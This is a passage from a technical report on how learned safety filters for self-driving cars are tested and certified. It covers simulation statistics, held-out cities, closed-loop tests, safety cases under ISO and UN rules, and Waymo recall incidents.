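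The result also depends on p. If leaders actually brake hard in 1 in 2,000 encounters, the failure rate in the example is 25 per million, and more runs won't correct the estimate of 5 per million. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the weighted total because the runs carry different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops limits for weighted samples of finite size, but these cover only sampling error, not errors in the traffic model.

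### Generated scenes

A generator can turn ordinary recordings into dangerous scenes. Theocharous and colleagues reconstructed 53 recorded street scenes in 3D and moved a vehicle from each scene onto a collision course with the automated car. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 gave a path that the other vehicle could physically drive. After selecting varied examples and removing faulty ones, they kept 188 scenes, each of which took about 20 minutes of computing.

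If a filter fails in 10% of generated scenes, that rate applies only to the scenes this generator produces. To estimate a failure rate on the road, the tester would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in traffic. The figure also excludes scenes the generator can't make. The generator in *CriticalScenes*, for example, covers only threats from other vehicles and leaves out rear-end collisions and pedestrians.

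Generated drivers can also be unrealistically aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that simulated crashes often leave out the emergency response, in which a driver notices the danger and brakes or swerves. Its method uses data from real crashes to restore this response. Without it, a filter could fail the test because of encounters that a human driver would have helped to resolve. If simulated drivers respond too well, the filter will look safer than it is.

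### Holding out cities, weather and behaviour

Randomly splitting driving data into training and test sets is a poor way to test for distribution shift. Consecutive moments of one drive end up in both sets, so nearly every test scene also appears in the training data. Theocharous and colleagues avoided a version of this problem by keeping all variants of a reconstructed street in the same set.

To test a filter for use in a new city, the developer has to leave an entire city out of training and calibration. Such a test can reveal problems like the higher miss rate of Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor in Boston. To test for snow, or for a behaviour such as oncoming drivers accelerating, the developer has to leave out all examples of it. The developer should also hold out combinations, because a filter that copes with snow at home and with a new city in summer may still fail in a new city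 in snow.

When a developer tests a filter in cities left out of its training data, the number of cities limits the conclusion more than the number of scenes does. If ten cities are left out in turn and the filter performs well in all of them, it could still perform poorly in up to about a quarter of similar cities, at 95% confidence, even if the developer tested 100,000 scenes in each of the ten.

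Held-out data also stop being an independent test once engineers use the results to adjust the filter. If they change it after seeing its results in Boston, the Boston data have become part of development. With large pretrained models, it is harder to confirm that test data are new to the model, because their training data are hard to trace. *Fail2Drive* bans training on its own scenes but allows pretraining on internet data, which may contain similar objects.

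### Scenes in pairs

A lower score in a new city could have several causes, because the roads, traffic and weather may all have changed. *Fail2Drive* isolates the cause by using 100 pairs of routes. Each pair keeps the location and traffic the same and changes only one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Some pairs add a harmless object, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, to test for unnecessary reactions.

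The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. The success rate of a rule-based driver with exact knowledge of the scene fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the routes were hardly more difficult. The largest losses came from situations that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting when the whole road was blocked. The researchers chose the 17 kinds of change themselves, so the 22.8% does not predict how much performance would fall in a new city.

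In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used these pairs to test their hand-written filter, which they call a neuro-symbolic guard. The guard made the success rate much higher on unfamiliar routes and slightly lower on familiar ones, narrowing the gap between the two from 22.6 to 11.0 percentage points. The gain came from fewer collisions, but the guard also made driving slower.

| Result | Without the guard | With the guard |
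|---|---|---|
| Collisions with fixed objects, unfamiliar routes | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles, unfamiliar routes | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly, unfamiliar routes | 72.3% | 92.0% |

With 300 runs per column, collisions with fixed objects fell from 45 to 23, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller drop in collisions with vehicles, from 14 to 10, could be due to chance.

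On unfamiliar routes, the benchmark's main score, which combines progress with penalties, rose only from 79.5 to 80.0. The score penalises a stalled car much as it does a collision, so a filter that replaces crashes with delays gains little. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of familiar situations, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, which is a rough measure of unnecessary intervention. The published results are for the car as a whole, so they don't show how many of the remaining crashes happened because the guard missed the danger and how many because the car failed to stop in time.

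### Why the loop must be closed

In an open-loop test, the planner or filter receives recorded data, and its actions have no effect on what follows. Suppose a filter's steering corrections push the car 2 cm to one side at each step, with ten steps a second. In an open-loop test, every step starts again from the recorded position, so the error never exceeds 2 cm. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and the car is 1 m off its intended path after five seconds.

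An open-loop test can show whether a filter raises an alarm in a recorded scene, but not whether the fallback works, whether the planner steers back towards the danger afterwards, or whether the car behind can stop. Testing the last of these requires simulated drivers that react, because a follower that only repeats its recorded path will drive into any car that brakes unexpectedly.

Researchers often score planners in open loop by their distance from the trajectory in the data. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this limited evidence of safety, partly because it doesn't test whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. Theocharous and colleagues show how misleading open-loop scores can be. They trained two planners on their generated scenes, with an evasive trajectory as the correct answer for each scene, and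 then tested both planners on NeuroNCAP.

| Planner | Distance from the reference trajectory after 3 s | Collisions in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, before | 1.97 m | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, after | 2.39 m | 28.2% |
| UniAD, before | 16.77 m | 66.7% |
| UniAD, after | 1.99 m | 65.2% |

SparseDrive moved further from the reference and collided about half as often, but its error relative to ordinary human driving after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m. UniAD came much closer to the reference on dangerous scenes, but its collision rate changed by no more than chance could explain. A dangerous scene can have several good solutions, so a planner that brakes where the reference swerves may be many metres away from it without hitting anything.

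Open-loop collision counts can mislead as well. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on one set of generated scenes, its collision rate in replayed scenes fell from 1.67% to 0.63%, but its closed-loop collision rate rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. Good perception scores wouldn't have predicted the crashes either, because the original planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its closed-loop collisions.

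### How far to trust the simulator

A closed-loop result depends on how realistic the simulated cars, sensors and drivers are. *Fail2Drive* doesn't claim that its results carry over directly to real roads. Results can also differ widely between studies that use the same benchmark. On NeuroNCAP, Theocharous and colleagues measured a collision rate of 52.7% for the original SparseDrive, while Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%. With stationary vehicles, the planner collided in 56.3% of the first team's runs but earned nearly the maximum score in the second team's.

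The retrained planner in one study collided as often as the original planner in the other, probably because the set-ups differed, although neither paper discusses those differences. In both studies, training on dangerous scenes cut the collision rate by about half or slightly more, so the relative improvement is better supported than either absolute rate, and neither rate predicts how often a planner would collide on real roads.

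Simulator error also limits how much additional runs can show. The failure rate on the road is at most the failure rate in the simulator plus the share of encounters in which the two outcomes differ. Suppose a filter passes 30,000 independent simulated encounters, which limits its simulated failure rate to 0.01%. If the simulator gives the wrong outcome in 0.1% of encounters, for example because it leaves out low sun or worn tyres, the limit on the road is 0.11%. Even if the filter passed a million more simulated encounters, that limit would stay above 0.1%.

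Testers have to measure the simulator's error separately, by using a real car on a test track to repeat a random sample of the simulated encounters. If the simulated and real outcomes agree in all of 300 pairs, they could still differ in up to 1% of encounters, at 95% confidence. Passing more simulated runs can't bring the upper bound on the filter's real failure rate below that 1%, and the 1% applies only to encounters that testers can safely stage.

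## What a safety case for a learned filter must contain

A company that wants to deploy a learned filter has to explain what its test results prove and why they apply to the roads where the car will drive. It does this in a safety case, which consists of a claim about safety, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each.

### From a claim to its evidence

Suppose a company claims that on divided motorways, at up to 110 km/h and in temperatures above freezing, dangerous decisions by the car's planner will cause at most one collision per 10 million km. It might argue that the planner makes a dangerous decision at most once per 10,000 km, and that the filter fails to prevent the resulting collision at most once in 1,000 times. Records from supervised drives could support the planner's figure. Supporting the filter's figure would take about 3,000 independent dangerous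 encounters without a failure. The company would need a separate claim for collisions caused by needless braking.

Both figures can change while the evidence on file stays the same. If the planner makes three times as many dangerous decisions in a new city, and the filter misses 1 in 100 of them, there will be a collision every 333,000 km, 30 times the claimed rate. The safety case therefore has to list the conditions behind each figure, how the company would notice that one no longer holds, and what would happen next. For a filter with a learned value function, the list might begin like this:

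| Condition | Evidence before release | Monitor in service | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is inside its ODD | Weather records, maps, tests at the limits of the ODD | Road temperature, weather data, notices of closures | Slow down and leave the motorway |
| Cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Recordings that include emergency stops | Measured braking of every car ahead | Brake fully, then raise the limit for the whole fleet |
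| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Brake tests on wet roads with worn tyres | Braking achieved compared with braking commanded | Drive more slowly and leave longer gaps |
| The estimated safety margin isn't too high | Held-out cities, searches for failures, random samples | Predicted margin compared with the margin that followed | Hand over to a rule-based filter |
| The fallback works in the states where it takes over | Closed-loop tests from those states | Outcome of every intervention | Restrict the ODD until engineers find the cause |

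Some of these monitors react too late to help the car that triggers them. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind can only brake as hard as possible, but the company can raise b_lead for the rest of its fleet. In the earlier RSS example, this would lengthen the safe distance from 66 to 77 m.

A large fleet also encounters rare violations much sooner than a single car. Waymo's robotaxis were covering about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that rate, a violation that happens once per million miles would occur about twice a week. One car driving 12,000 miles a year would take 83 years on average to encounter it.

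The safety margin is the hardest condition to monitor because, as in ACoFi, the later margin often comes from the same network.

### What the standards and the UN regulation ask for

Three standards and a new UN regulation guide developers in writing a safety case, but none sets a maximum failure rate for a learned filter.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera network mistaking a painted wall for open road. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios they haven't thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety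 case must address.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses and lorries, among other vehicles. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) said the regulation won't enter into force for countries that have notified their disagreement or their intention not to apply it.

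Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft under which manufacturers must submit a safety case, run an auditable safety management system, and show that their simulations and track tests are credible. They must also report serious occurrences once the vehicles are in use.

| Document | Learned components and data | Monitoring in service | Left to the developer |
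|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Look for conditions that trigger errors, in known and unknown scenarios | Watch for newly discovered hazards | Which risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and check the data for gaps | Reassess the component when conditions change | Metrics and thresholds |
| UL 4600 | Argue that the training data cover the ODD and that retraining hasn't caused new faults | Track indicators that would show a claim to be false | How safe the vehicle has to be |
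| UN Regulation No. 185 | Make a case for the whole driving system, including its learned parts | Report serious occurrences to the authorities | Many test methods and pass/fail limits |

The UN chose this flexibility deliberately. At a March 2026 session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety cases, management and monitoring than on strict tests, according to the record published by GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed test would be hard to write for designs as different as RSS and a neural value function. But two companies could satisfy the same regulation with very different failure rates, so safety depends heavily on how well the authorities can question a safety case. The guidance on what evidence they should expect was still a draft in spring 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*,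 2026).

California has moved in a similar direction. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports that a draft of its rules required manufacturers to submit safety cases, which outside experts could help review. The draft also required companies with deployed fleets to report failures of the driving system every quarter. The state approved its new regulations in April 2026.

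### Two commercial designs

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every trajectory the planner proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and steps in if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Probably the limits are fixed and learned components help judge whether a trajectory breaks them, but Waymo doesn't explain which parts are fixed and which are learned.

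Waymo calls this layer independent, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a single foundation model that both generates trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the filter relies heavily on those signals, an object the model fails to recognise could be missing from both the plan and the check. The same model underlies Waymo's simulator and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving in its records, so some of the evidence in a safety case could share the planner's blind spots.

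The chip maker NVIDIA combines an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, with a parallel stack that has its own safety-certified perception and planning. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief shows safety guardrails, signals for anomalies and uncertainty, and either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan as the result. NVIDIA describes the guardrails, which include automatic emergency braking, as deterministic and rule-based. The design resembles the simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over from an advanced one.

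Neither company's description of these checks gives the figures a safety case needs most, including what share of dangerous plans the filter accepts, what share of harmless ones it rejects, how often its fallback succeeds, and how these rates change on unfamiliar roads. Both companies also omit the limits they assume on other drivers' behavior. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites outside assessments of its hardware, software and development processes, but certifying a process does not measure how often the filter errs. Regulators may have access to more information than the public does.

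### What 200 million miles can show

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The company reports a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, this is ample mileage for comparing injury rates, but comparing fatality rates would take 275 million miles without a death.

The record is strong evidence that the whole vehicle, with its maps, sensors and remote staff, has driven safely on the roads and in the conditions that Waymo chose. It is much weaker evidence about the filter, because a planner that hardly ever proposes anything dangerous would produce the same record with a poor filter. If the planner made one dangerous proposal per million miles, 200 million miles would contain about 200 tests of the filter, spread over many software versions. Waymo could count those proposals and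 publish the results, which would be more informative than driving more miles.

### Manoeuvres that the onboard checks didn't stop

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a vehicle such as the school bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

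Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and the company had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The fix prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 citations.

A filter that checks every plan against traffic laws should have rejected these manoeuvres. The recall report doesn't mention the validation layer, so outsiders can't tell whether it lacked a suitable rule, received the same wrong predictions as the planner, or wasn't yet making this check. The car's collision avoidance was still working, but the bus may hide a child from every sensor, which is one reason to wait even when the road looks clear.

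The incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was the human fallback, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

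On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed it. The fix may still have had some effect, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the later period covers most of a year and a growing fleet. But the Austin case shows that the original software fault was not the only cause of the incidents.

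In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The monitor had worked but the response was wrong, so a safety case that listed only the detection rate for floodwater would have missed the fault. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

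### New cities, failed fixes and retesting

Companies usually enter a new area in stages. California requires them to test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for deployment, and light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By Kalra and Paddock's figures, an average human driver would have only about a one in ten chance of a reported crash in 50,000 miles. The required testing can therefore expose a car that drives badly but is too short to confirm a low crash rate.

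Violations of the filter's assumptions can warn of a problem before anyone crashes. Suppose cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² once per 100,000 km in the home city, and the test fleet in a new city records three such cases in its first 20,000 km. If the old rate still applied, the chance of three or more cases in that distance would be about 0.1%. The company should then stop the expansion and recalculate the limit, even if every car stopped in time. It can also run the filter in the background while a human drives and record when the filter would have intervened, although this doesn't test the fallback.

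Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve readiness criteria the company applies before entering a new area, introducing a new vehicle or releasing a safety-relevant software update. The school bus fault shows why updates need such a review. An existing feature that clears the way for buses became dangerous when a different part of the software changed. Testing only the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed the fault, so a company has to repeat the closed-loop tests for every component that uses the changed output.

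Fixes need the same care. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in six incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in some cases the software had failed to recognise the zone, and in others it had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

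*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company paused freeway driving in all its other markets. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

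Two rounds of fixes had failed to solve the problem. Construction zones vary so much that a car can pass every test built from past incidents and still misread the next zone. A safety case for the return to freeways would need tests on kinds of closure that the engineers hadn't used to develop the fix. The seven cars of 18 May also show that failures within a fleet are not independent. When every car runs the same software, one unfamiliar layout can make many of them fail on the same day. A gradual return, with a few cars on a few routes, would limit the number exposed to any remaining fault.

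### Should a rule-based check sit beneath a learned one?

A company can put a simple rule-based check beneath the learned filter, so that the rule can override the filter. A rule based on measured distance can stop the car for an object that no network recognises, such as the painted wall. The evidence for the rule also stays valid when engineers retrain the learned filter, as long as the software that supplies the rule's inputs stays the same. And a regulator can read the rule and dispute its numbers.

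Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues for some kind of separate check. He told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. The Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that this argument also suits Waymo commercially, because higher safety requirements would favour a company with its head start.

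One argument against a rule-based layer concerns the gap it requires between cars. In the earlier example at 30 m/s, the RSS rule requires 66 m, while a filter that has learned to expect gentler braking accepts 47 m. If the rule has the final say, the car must still leave 66 m, so the learned filter doesn't shorten the gap. If engineers relax the rule to 47 m, it no longer protects the car when the one ahead brakes harder than the filter has learned to expect.

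Rules also depend on perception, so even an excellent rule can fail. The car in Austin needed to know whether the bus's signals were active to follow the rule "Stay stopped while the bus has its stop arm out", and it received the wrong answer. In the construction zones, a rule based on stopping distance might not have triggered braking, since a closed lane can be physically empty. Waymo prefers models that learn from data over what it calls "brittle human priors", even though its filter enforces hard limits. More rules also mean more needless stops, some of which could cause rear-end collisions.

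These objections are good reasons to keep the rule-based layer small, but not to omit it. It works best for solid obstacles whose distance and speed the sensors can measure directly, preferably through a radar or lidar channel that bypasses the learned model. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 75 m to stop, so the layer could trigger braking whenever a stationary object in the car's path is closer than that distance plus an allowance for response time. Such a rule would rarely interfere with normal motorway driving, where the vehicles ahead are moving. Following distances, closed lanes and hand signals would still depend on learned estimates, so the safety case would need separate evidence for each.
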